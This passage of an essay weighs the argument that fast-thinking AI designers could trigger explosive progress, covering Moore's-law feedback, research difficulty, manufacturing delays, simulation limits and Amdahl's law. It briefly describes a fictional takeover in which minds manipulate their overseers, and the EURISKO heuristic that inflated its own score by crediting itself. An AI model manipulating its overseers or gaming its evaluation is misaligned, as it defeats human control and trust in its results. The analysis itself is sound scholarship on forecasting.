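If *r* is 1, this gives the original four years, and if *r* is 1.5, it gives eight. If *r* is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *r* is above 2, progress slows down even though the designers keep getting faster.

The best-known evidence on *r* comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. They found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, a result the philosopher David Thorstad cites in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). The industry kept pace with Moore's law by putting in about 18 times as much research effort. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times over those 43 years, so the effort needed for each doubling was just under 1.15 times (18^(1/21.5))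 the effort needed for the one before.

If each doubling takes 15% more work than the last (*r* = 1.15), Yudkowsky's series adds up to 4.7 years. The added difficulty makes little difference because the designers' speed doubles each time.

But Bloom and his co-authors measured progress by the number of transistors on a chip, and the plateau in clock rates showed that more transistors do not by themselves make a mind think faster. On Erdil's figures, five years of new chips raised the top speed of Llama 3 70B by only about 45%. At that rate, speed takes more than nine years to double. If each later doubling took half as long as the one before, speed would reach infinity in almost 19 years.

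### A three-month delay

Thinking faster can shorten the work that *r* measures, but not every other step. Suppose each doubling also requires a fixed three months, roughly the time a factory takes to process an advanced chip. With *r* at 1, ten doublings take four years of design work and two and a half years of waiting, or about 6.5 years in total. Infinitely many doublings can no longer happen in a finite time, because each one adds a three-month wait. Growth instead settles at one doubling every three months, or sixteenfold a year.

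During the tenth doubling, the designers think 512 times faster than people. They finish their two years of work in 34 hours and then wait three months for the chips, which is 128 years at their speed.

| Assumptions | Years to 1,000 times human speed | Years to a million times | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human designers, doubling every two years | 20 | 40 | never |
| *r* = 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
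| *r* = 1.15 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| *r* = 1.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| *r* = 2 | 20 | 40 | never |
| *r* = 1, with a three-month delay | 6.5 | 9.0 | never |
| *r* = 1.15, with a three-month delay | 7.2 | 9.7 | never |

The speed argument needs a mind that thinks a thousand or a million times faster than a person, not infinitely faster. Even with the delay, the designers reach a thousandfold speedup in about seven years, compared with 20 for people. If the delay were a full year per doubling, they would take about 15 years. The length of the unavoidable delay therefore matters more than a modest rise in difficulty.

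### Hanson's objections

Yudkowsky had made the argument on the Extropians list in November 1996. He wrote that nobody needed greater intelligence to outrun any task, since "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Hanson replied briefly that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two *subjective* years.

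William Kitchen, another contributor, rejected the first objection and supported the second. He pointed out that the argument starts from machines that are already about as intelligent as people, and that from there more speed is enough. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open when machines will reach that level. In his essay, Yudkowsky expected computers to reach human equivalence around 2035 if progress continued at its old rate. Vinge, by contrast, expected the software to take much longer than the hardware.

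Chess programs offer some evidence about how computing power turns into ability. A post on the singularity from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy notes that their Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. The Elo scale is logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, and each additional 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. The programs' odds against a fixed opponent therefore also grew exponentially, so the ratings alone don't show whether progress in chess was slow.

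Kitchen thought the two-subjective-years assumption was probably wrong because the designers of 1996 had simulators, design-rule checkers and programs that routed the wiring, all of which improved as computers did. The number of designers had also grown considerably. The historical doubling time of two years therefore did not reflect a fixed level of design ability. Kitchen expected that intelligent machines would perhaps shorten the doubling time but then leave it constant. Michael Lorrey corrected the two years to eighteen months, which would cut the total from four years to three but did not answer Hanson.

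Hanson returned to the argument during the 1998 debate on Vinge. In a post preserved by Finney and colleagues, he called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He was not sure whose thinking Yudkowsky meant to count. If Yudkowsky meant all of humanity, chip progress had not sped up to match the tripling of the world's population since 1930. If he meant only hardware researchers, it had not sped up in proportion to their growing numbers either. Hanson asked whether anyone had figures on this. He did not think that doubling the number of researchers the next year would halve the doubling time.

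Bloom and his co-authors supplied such figures 22 years later, and the figures support Hanson's guess. The industry increased its research effort eighteenfold while chips kept doubling at about the same pace. This does not refute Yudkowsky's argument. We should expect a steady pace if each doubling took 15% more work and the industry put in 15% more effort each time. The industry never increased its effort by 100% with each doubling, as Yudkowsky's designers would.

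The same figures could also mean that extra researchers added little because something else limited progress, such as the time it takes to build factories or the rate at which customers replace old machines. In that case, faster researchers would add little too. It is hard to tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because the number of researchers, the number of factories and the size of markets all grew together.

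Hanson made a more general objection in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He argued that a one-time increase in clock speed, which shortens various calculations, produces a one-time drop in the cost of some kinds of production. World output then jumps to a higher level, but there is no reason for it to keep growing faster afterwards. He added that computers had made engineers effectively smarter for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the engineers' tasks had become harder.

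He is right about a single speed-up, but Yudkowsky was describing a chain of them, in which each jump helps to produce the next. The outcome therefore depends on how much each jump helps. By 2008 Yudkowsky thought that existing computers helped their designers very little. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would cut the doubling time of Moore's law from 18 months to about 17. Ten years is between six and seven doublings, so each doubling would shorten the next by less than 1%. If nothing else changed, computer speed would take about 175 years to reach infinity at this rate.

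In 1998, Damien Sullivan wrote that each generation of chips already helps engineers design the next, and that they probably could not build current chips without the previous ones. He expected this to continue as computers took over more of the work, but asked, "would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why." One possible answer is that a design tool speeds up only part of an engineer's job. Once the engineer also runs on the chip, a faster chip speeds up all of the engineer's thinking, but not the manufacturing.

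### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Hanson the same day, saying that he had written the passage as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He wrote that recursive Moore's law, as an actual scenario, "does not describe a plausible situation". He saw no justification for assuming that the old doubling time would continue forever, or that artificial researchers would have exactly the same abilities as human ones.

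He still defended it as a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and increases in intelligence, all of which he expected to make progress faster. He also thought it showed that once machines can influence the speed of progress, people can no longer judge that speed by humanity's past record. His own estimate was much shorter than four years. He expected the Singularity between one hour and one year after somebody built an intelligence with transhuman scientific abilities.

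The scenario also leaves out rising difficulty, manufacturing delays and physical limits on chips. These would all slow progress, so four years is not a conservative estimate. With *r* at 1.15 and a three-month delay, the calculation still gives a thousandfold speed-up in about seven years, which is easier to defend and arguably dramatic enough.

Yudkowsky relied on Drexler for his answer to manufacturing delays. He wrote that Drexler, who understood the molecular physics, had assured him that fast infrastructure was possible. If Drexler ever worried about programming such fast computers, Yudkowsky would assure him that this was more likely to work than nanotechnology. Each part of the argument therefore rested on a different specialist's confidence, and Yudkowsky admitted that he knew nobody who understood all of it well enough to project the whole curve.

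### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad disputes the broader claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they far surpass people. His objections apply equally to growth in speed. He thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, because rapid growth often stops. For example, the hyperbola fitted to world population in a well-known 1960 model reaches infinity in 2026, but the world now has a little over eight billion people.

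Thorstad expects growth to stop partly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

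He seems right about that, but rising difficulty stops the acceleration only if *r* reaches 2, and for chips it has been well below that. Thorstad writes that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of improvement. At 15% per doubling, the work becomes about 16 times harder over twenty doublings, but by then Yudkowsky's designers are a million times faster.

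Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. A doubling that takes two years would then still take at least 2.4 months. This is close to the three-month delay and also rules out an infinity. It limits growth to about 32-fold a year, which would still be far faster than anything in the history of computing.

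Thorstad also notes that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others thought it had already ended. If chips cannot double in speed another ten times, the designers will not become a thousand times faster by designing better chips to run on.

### Whether current feedback is strong enough

AI researchers can also improve software, which does not require manufacturing new chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. This loop increases algorithmic efficiency, which doubles whenever researchers can train a model to the same level with half as much computation.

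Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training chips. In their model this requires

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. They estimate the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This means that *r*, as used above, is 2. Each doubling of efficiency takes about twice as much research effort as the last, so software is a much less favourable case than chips were.

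They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. Their estimate of the third factor, 6.5, implies that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The second factor is the least certain, so they calculate how large it would have to be, and find that each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. The 4.5 points would then double research effort, which is just enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency.

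Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about half, but the next doubling would need twice as much effort. With no more people or chips, each doubling would therefore take about a third longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although it appears to be strengthening.

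The conclusion depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all parts of training are counted. If that figure replaced the threefold one and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. If Claude only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, below the threshold with either figure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. That would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

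Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. AI may speed up work on only some algorithms. The others would then eventually use most of the computation and limit the overall improvement. Some improvements also have little room to continue. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient on that chip.

Cunningham and colleagues see computing power as another possible limit, because many algorithmic advances have helped large training runs more than small ones. In their extreme example, better algorithms stop helping once there isn't enough computing power to use them. Fast software researchers would then have to wait for more chips and for the factories that make them.

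## Whether simulation can replace experiment

A fast mind that has to wait for a factory or a laboratory loses much of its advantage. Vinge and Drexler both knew this and expected fast minds to do most of their testing in computer simulations, which would speed up along with their thinking.

Vinge argued that faster simulation would accelerate progress. Animals can invent things, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests changes on living animals, so that "the world acts as its own simulator." Humans can ask "what if" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge thought that machines running these simulations at much higher speeds would make our future as different from our past as we are from the lower animals.

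Natural selection is slow. According to If Anyone Builds It, a mutation that gives its carriers 3% more offspring takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or about 19,000 years for humans. A person who thinks of a better way to transport water can try it the same afternoon.

In the 1998 debate, Vinge restated the point in terms of hardware. He said people were building devices that could run simulations faster than a brain can, and he found it plausible that the resulting progress would look almost vertical. In a post preserved by Finney and colleagues, Finney added that the simulations could also be larger and more detailed, and gave the example of Deep Blue, which could examine billions of chess positions. Chess is a favourable example because a program that has the rules has everything it needs to simulate the game correctly.

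Natural selection is slow, but its trials take place in the real world and so cannot misrepresent it. A simulated trial is only as good as the model behind it. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his 1986 book, gives a similar account of the origin of thought, borrowed partly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A flatworm learns a maze by taking wrong turns. An animal with an internal model of the world can reject a dangerous action without trying it, but it has to improve the model by acting on its predictions and seeing what happens. Thinking ahead saves trials once earlier trials have made the model good.

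### EURISKO and automated engineering

Drexler expected engineers to hand over more and more of their work to software that proposed designs and tested them in simulation. At first the engineer would sketch a design and the system would refine it. Later the engineer would only state goals and choose among the results, and eventually the software would need no help.

His main evidence was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could invent new ones and judge how useful they were. In 1981 Lenat used it to enter the national tournament of Traveller TCS, a futuristic naval war game with two hundred pages of rules about what a fleet could cost and do. He gave EURISKO the rules, some starting heuristics and a program that simulated battles. EURISKO designed and tested fleets all night, and in the morning Lenat threw out the poor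 ones and steered it towards better ones. He credited himself with about 60 percent of the result and EURISKO with about 40.

The other players laughed at the fleet, but it won every round, even though nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet. In 1983 the organisers told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered and won, so he did not enter.

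This was a real achievement, but the war game resembles chess in that its rules, which ran to two hundred pages, fully determined what happened in a battle. A fleet that won in a correct simulation would therefore also win in the tournament, whereas a real navy has no complete set of rules from which to simulate a battle at sea.

One of EURISKO's heuristics also reached the highest possible rating by crediting itself with helping to discover every valuable idea. A search for high scores will find flaws in the scoring as readily as good designs, and this matters more when the simulator is imperfect. Suppose a million designs are equally good, but a simulator misjudges each of them by a random amount. The simulator will overrate the highest-scoring design by almost five times the typical error, compared with about three times if there were only a thousand designs. A faster designer can search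 more designs, which makes a physical test of the winner more important.

Chip design comes closest to what Drexler described. By 1986, software could already turn a description of what a chip should do into a detailed layout with little human help. Engineers now simulate chips extensively before manufacture because mistakes are expensive. Even so, in a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of custom-chip projects did not need a second version. Many of the faults were in the logic, which follows rules that a simulator can reproduce exactly. A large chip has too many possible states for anyone to simulate them all.

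### Designs that wait for their tools

Drexler also expected engineers to design things that nobody could build yet. Once assemblers, his programmable molecular machines, looked likely, companies and governments would start designing molecular systems in simulation, so that years of quiet work "may well erupt into hardware with unprecedented suddenness". Automated engineering would produce more finished designs before assemblers arrived, making the sudden advance larger.

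Drexler used Leonardo da Vinci to test whether this could work. Leonardo drew ball bearings about three hundred years before people used them, and gears with an improved tooth shape almost two hundred years before anyone made them, but his flying machines could never have flown. According to Drexler, Leonardo understood geometry and leverage well, so his other machines needed only better parts, but nobody in his time could calculate the forces on a wing.

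Drexler therefore distinguished engineering from science. Engineers can design ahead when they already know the relevant laws of nature, but nobody can predict the content of new scientific knowledge, because that would mean already having it. He also thought engineers could tolerate some ignorance. The designer of a suspension bridge doesn't need to know the exact stress in a cable or the exact stress that would break it, as long as the first is safely below the second.

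In 1998, for example, Robert Freitas, who studied medical uses of nanotechnology, designed an artificial red blood cell on paper. It was a diamond or sapphire-like sphere, a thousandth of a millimetre across, filled with compressed oxygen. He calculated that the sphere could withstand 100,000 atmospheres and set the working pressure at only 1,000, so it would survive even if he had overestimated its strength by a factor of nearly a hundred. By his figures, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells.

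Freitas based his view of how the body would react to the cells on diamond's chemical inertness and the existing use of diamond-like coatings on some medical devices. That is a reasonable start, but it is little evidence of how an immune system would respond to trillions of hard particles in the blood. A safety factor can't resolve that uncertainty, so someone would have to inject the particles and observe the response.

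### Hands as fast as the mind

Drexler conceded that automated engineers would still need experiments, but thought this would slow them less than people might expect. In his view, much of today's testing is needed because ordinary materials are hard to predict. Nobody can say in advance how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, because its strength depends on tiny cracks and on how the factory processed it. Assemblers would put every atom where the design called for it, so engineers could calculate what they now have to test. They would experiment only when that was faster or cheaper than calculating, or when they lacked some basic knowledge.

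The remaining experiments would be quick. Small things can move back and forth faster than large ones, just as an insect's wing beats faster than a person can flap an arm. An assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a person's and could move back and forth about fifty million times as fast. Drexler assumed only a million movements per second. To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, that would look like one movement per second, about the pace of a person working at a bench. Assemblers would build microscopic apparatus in minutes (still years to such a mind) and could run a million experiments at once.

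In the speed argument, molecular nanotechnology therefore reduced the need for experiments and made the remaining ones fast enough to be worth waiting for. Without it, a fast mind has to work with ordinary alloys and laboratories, and with people who work normal hours.

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if either superintelligence or nanotechnology arrived without the other. With nanotechnology alone, he expected very fast progress by the standards of the day but no Singularity, because human designers would struggle with complicated machines and would need several years before most products came from nanotechnology. With superintelligence alone, he thought there might still be a Singularity, though presumably nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days. Important features of the world could still change very quickly, he wrote, especially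 if they include experiences and intelligent processing. Much of this change would thus take place inside computers, where it would not have to wait for manufacturing.

Bostrom thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology would each soon lead to the other, and that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. He was discussing minds better than ours, so his answer doesn't necessarily apply to minds that are only faster. It also leaves the difficulty that a fast mind would have to build the first assembler with slow laboratory equipment, because it would not yet have assemblers to speed up the physical work.

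Yudkowsky's argument depended on nanotechnology too, because he relied on Drexler's assurance about fast infrastructure. During the 1998 debate he also posted a parody of it in biblical verse, in which each writer has only an amateur's grasp of other fields, trusts his own most, and describes the Singularity in its terms. Drexler speaks of high-speed intelligence because he works with nanoseconds and picoseconds. The science-fiction writers, who have watched governments mismanage the space programme, predict that a lack of infrastructure will defeat the superintelligent.

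### What chemists can calculate

Simulation ought to do best in chemistry. Physicists have known the equations that govern electrons in molecules since the 1920s, so chemists could in principle calculate almost everything they now measure, but the calculations require too much computation. The table shows how the computation grows for three methods, and what a computer a million times faster would add.

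| Method | Growth of the work | Gain from a computer a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Density functional theory, the usual approximation | cube of the molecule's size | molecules 100 times larger |
| Coupled cluster, a much more accurate approximation | seventh power of its size | molecules 7 times larger |
| Exact solution | at least doubles with each added electron | at most about 20 more electrons |

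Vinge's argument depends on faster simulation bringing a comparable gain in what people can find out. The gain is far smaller with accurate methods, because the computation they need rises steeply with the size of the system being simulated. Better methods can help more than faster machines, and a fast mind might be good at finding such methods.

A recent success came from a better method. Density functional theory takes relatively little computation because it replaces part of the exact calculation with an approximate formula, which is the main source of its errors. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) describes a neural network that researchers at Microsoft trained to supply this formula, using energies they had computed with slower, more accurate methods. On a standard test of the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, its typical error was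 about 1 kilocalorie per mole. Chemists call this "chemical accuracy" because it is about as good as a careful measurement. For comparison, breaking a single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 83 kilocalories per mole.

This is a case of simulation replacing experiment as Vinge and Drexler hoped, but even chemical accuracy has limits. The speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross:

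rate ∝ e^(−barrier ÷ *RT*)

At room temperature *RT* is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole, so an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about five, and an error of 3 by a factor of more than 150. A designer might tolerate a factor of five in one step, but many chemical processes have dozens of steps.

### What biologists have to measure

A human cell contains roughly a hundred trillion atoms, so nobody can calculate its behaviour from the laws of physics. Biologists instead train models on measurements of cells and hope the models will predict the results of new experiments. Such a model could let a fast mind test a drug or a genetic change without waiting for cells to grow.

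In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven of these models, five of them large "foundation models" trained on data from many cells. One of their data sets came from human cells in which experimenters had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of raising the other pairs' activity.

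None of the seven models predicted the combined effect of raising the activity of two genes as well as adding up the measured effects of each gene. This sum cannot predict any interaction between genes, which is often what biologists want to know about. Later models may do better, especially with more data. But running these seven a million times faster would not have made their predictions more accurate, and the experimenters would still have had to raise the activity of the genes and measure the result.

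### Learning more from each experiment

A fast mind might need very few experiments because it would learn so much from each one. Yudkowsky made this case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to change brightness, one per second, in a pattern that forms a picture, and another picture follows years later. Humanity is a simulation on a computer in a larger universe, where the senders live. The senders think very slowly, so people have years to study each picture. They work out the physics of the senders' world, learn how to manipulate the senders, and take control of that world before the senders notice anything.

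The story shows well how much careful people could do with a little data and a lot of time. It is weaker as evidence, because the author decides which guesses turn out to be right. Its characters are also both faster and much cleverer than real people, so it mixes the two advantages that Vinge separated.

Yudkowsky also claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one. Critics have objected that three frames could not reveal the laws of physics. He claimed less than that, but the superintelligence still could not tell from the apple whether general relativity or Newton's theory was right. Over a one-metre fall on Earth, the two theories differ by about a nanometre, while one webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. A real machine would be much better off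 because it could read about the experiments that people have already done.

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book gives a more practical version of the argument. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* lists several ways a machine could get results sooner. It could think harder until it found a faster test that was just as reliable, or build devices that ran experiments faster. It could also run many quick but unreliable tests in parallel, or combine many tests into one and accept data that are hard to interpret, since a fast thinker could interpret them quickly.

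Combining tests can help enormously. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. A technician could test them one at a time, or number them in binary and mix ten pools, putting a drop of each sample into the pools that match the 1s in its number. The ten results then spell out the number of the contaminated sample, and all ten tests can run together. A little thought has replaced up to a thousand tests with ten. More thought will not reduce the ten any further, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 cases. In general,

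number of yes-or-no tests ≥ log₂(number of possibilities)

Running unreliable tests in parallel also works, but only against errors the tests don't share. If a quick test is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict of 21 tests is right about 97% of the time. But if the tests use mouse cells and the drug being tested affects mice differently from people, all 21 will make the same error.

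Drug discovery offers some support for the reply. Chai Discovery, a company that designs proteins with AI, reported in 2025 that it had designed antibodies for 52 targets and tested no more than 20 designs for each. It found at least one antibody that bound for half of the targets. Without this method, researchers often screen enormous numbers of candidates, so it greatly reduces the amount of testing. But about 84% of the designs failed, and the company had to make and test them to learn which ones. An antibody that binds to its target must also be safe and effective in patients to be useful as a drug.

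The supplement also gives the example of robots that learn to move entirely in simulation. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* accepts that this works for some fairly simple physical tasks, and cites a robot hand that OpenAI trained to solve a Rubik's Cube. In 2019 OpenAI gave the hand's software about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The simulator was inaccurate, so the engineers kept changing its friction, sizes and weights until the software could handle the real world as one more variation. The real hand then solved moderately scrambled cubes 60% of the time and the most thoroughly scrambled ones 20%. This was an impressive way to make up for a poor simulator, but it needed engineers who knew which properties to vary, and the hand was still unreliable after all that practice.

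How much time a fast mind can save therefore depends on what it is trying to build. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* proposes studying one technology at a time and estimating how long the work would take, given the number of AI workers, their speed and the physical equipment they control. The early writers mostly inferred how fast the work would go from the speed of the workers alone.

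### Where molecular nanotechnology stands

By 2026 nobody had built an assembler or any other machine that makes large, useful products atom by atom. Scientists can move individual atoms on a surface with the tip of a microscope, but this is slow and has little in common with the factory Drexler had in mind. Drexler came to regard tiny self-copying assemblers as needlessly complex and gave up the idea. In the 2006 edition he described a ten-kilogram desktop factory that would make ten kilograms of products in a few hours or less.

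That year a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's more technical work. By his account, it found that the error rates, speed and energy efficiency of such machines "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". It called for experiments to connect the theory with reality. Drexler welcomed this as the first competent review in twenty years, but its finding leaves the speed argument without a firm figure for how fast the machines would work.

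Biology has progressed further than mechanical assembly. Drexler noted in 2006 that researchers could design and make a new protein in weeks, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for designing proteins and predicting their structures by computer. Drexler had always seen proteins as a possible route to better molecular machines. Proteins are still far from a general-purpose factory, and biologists have to grow cells or order the proteins from a laboratory to find out whether a design works.

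In a 2013 Overcoming Bias post, *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson praised Drexler's physics and guessed that in 27 years the world had come 10% to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology, with no sign of acceleration. He concluded that one to three centuries remained, although steady progress at those rates would take 63 to 243 more years. He also complained that Drexler gave no reason to expect nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, apart from how fast it would work once people had it.

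A reader replied that the estimate was reasonable for human researchers but that machine intelligence could speed up the work. It might, but the speed argument depends on nanotechnology to make fast minds effective, so it would be circular to assume that fast minds will produce nanotechnology quickly. Whether they would depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess in If Anyone Builds It is that a superintelligence could solve the engineering problems mainly by thinking, and that the testing need not take very long. They point to the ribosome, which assembles proteins from genetic instructions in living cells, as proof that programmable molecular factories are possible and as a tool for making the next kind. They also say that their wider argument does not depend on this guess, and the takeover story in their book does not use general-purpose molecular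 manufacturing.

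## What waiting for the world costs a fast mind

Simulation can replace some experiments, but a fast mind still has to wait for the rest. This was a central part of Max More's 1998 comment on Vinge. More had no doubt that people would eventually build AI with human abilities, and he granted that speeding it up would probably be easy. But he wrote that a superfast human-level mind "would still need to conduct experiments and await their results", and that it would also need slower minds to cooperate.

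More thought that even a mind much cleverer than ours would face these delays. He looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, but did not expect to change the world single-handedly. He would need plenty of money and would have to work with people, companies and other machines, mostly at the pace of large organisations. Physical changes would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology came first. He cited the precedent of computers, which businesses had used widely for decades. They had begun to see clear productivity gains only in the previous few years, as they redesigned their work around the machines.

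Max More still expected superintelligent machines to pull the rest of the economy along with them, and progress to become faster than people were used to. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, his dialogue with the inventor, lists the surge as one meaning of "Singularity". Another is a runaway in which superintelligent machines follow immediately from human-level AI and leave people behind.

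In 1998 the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford put the objection in mathematical terms. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning that nothing works perfectly. The three-month manufacturing delay in Yudkowsky's doubling series was such a term, and it removed the infinity but left very fast growth.

### Amdahl's law

More gave no figures, but a rule from computing can help. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer would help less than many people hoped, because part of a program has to run one step at a time. Others later turned his argument into a formula, which also works for a fast mind. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that people now spend thinking, and let the rest be waiting that faster thought does not shorten. If the thinking and the waiting never overlap, then

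speed-up of the whole project = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the project that is thinking (*p*) | *s* = 10 | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

If nine-tenths of a project is thinking and the rest is waiting, a mind ten times faster than a person gets more than half of the greatest possible speedup. Making that mind another 100,000 times faster less than doubles the speedup. A mind a million times faster than a person can finish a project a thousand times faster only if waiting takes up no more than about 0.1% of the original time, or two hours in a working year.

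Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and two of them are spent on thinking, which includes choosing a target in the body, designing the molecule, planning the trials and analysing the results. The other eight are spent making the drug, testing it in animals, recruiting patients, following them and waiting for regulators. The assumed share of time spent thinking, *p*, is therefore 0.2. A mind ten times faster than a person would finish in 8.2 years. At a thousand times human speed it would need eight years and 18 hours, and at a million times, eight years and one minute.

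Software development involves much less waiting, but the overall speedup depends on which parts of the work get faster. The blogger Philipp Dubach estimates that writing code is 25% to 35% of the work. Suppose that in a one-year project, 30% of the time goes on writing code, 60% on other thinking such as planning and checking, and 10% on waiting for machines and customers. A tool that wrote the code instantly but sped up nothing else (*p* = 0.3) would cut the project to about eight and a half months. A human-equivalent mind that did all of the thinking at *s* = 1,000 (*p* = 0.9) would finish in 37 days.

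### Ways to wait less

A defender of the speed argument can reply that *p* is not fixed. These shares describe how people work, and people have little reason to avoid a week's wait in a project that takes them a year of thought. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human, that week lasts 19 years. Such a mind would have a strong incentive to look for a way to avoid the wait, and plenty of time to look.

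One way is to start experiments before knowing whether they will be needed. Suppose a project takes ten experiments in a row, each lasting a month, and each yes-or-no result determines which experiment comes next. Done in turn, they take ten months. Someone who ran every experiment that might be needed, all at the same time, could finish in one month, but that would take

2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 experiments

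A fast mind could design all of these experiments while a person was still designing the second. But it would need a thousand laboratories and would discard about 99% of the results. A more modest plan, covering two steps at a time, would take five months and 15 experiments. Either plan saves time by spending more money, so part of More's objection remains.

The COVID-19 vaccines show how much people can shorten a wait when they try hard. Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Vaccines usually take many years to develop, but this time companies overlapped the stages of testing, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work.

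Both sides of the argument can use this example. The waits shrank enormously once people had a reason to shorten them, but this took billions of dollars from governments and tens of thousands of volunteers, and 11 months still remained. A designer who thought a million times faster would have saved two days of that. Such a designer might have saved much more time in the years beforehand, when researchers were working out how to make this type of vaccine, although that work also needed many experiments.

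A fast mind could also choose work that involves little waiting. Proving a theorem requires almost none, so it might do centuries' worth of mathematics while medicine advanced by a few years. It could also use the waits to prepare. During a month-long experiment, a mind at *s* = 1,000 would have 83 years to plan the next one. It would not get more results per year from the same laboratory, but it would probably learn more from each. John Gustafson made a similar reply to Amdahl in 1988, arguing that people with more powerful computers tend to run larger problems, so the part that does not speed up becomes a smaller share of the total.

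### A company that doubled its output of code

AI coding tools allow a limited test of these ideas, because they have made one stage of a long process much faster. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that somebody normally reviews before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

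The developers began using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. This is a sensible way to separate the effect of AI from anything else happening at the company, but it is less reliable than assigning the tools at random. Eager developers may have changed other habits when they started using AI.

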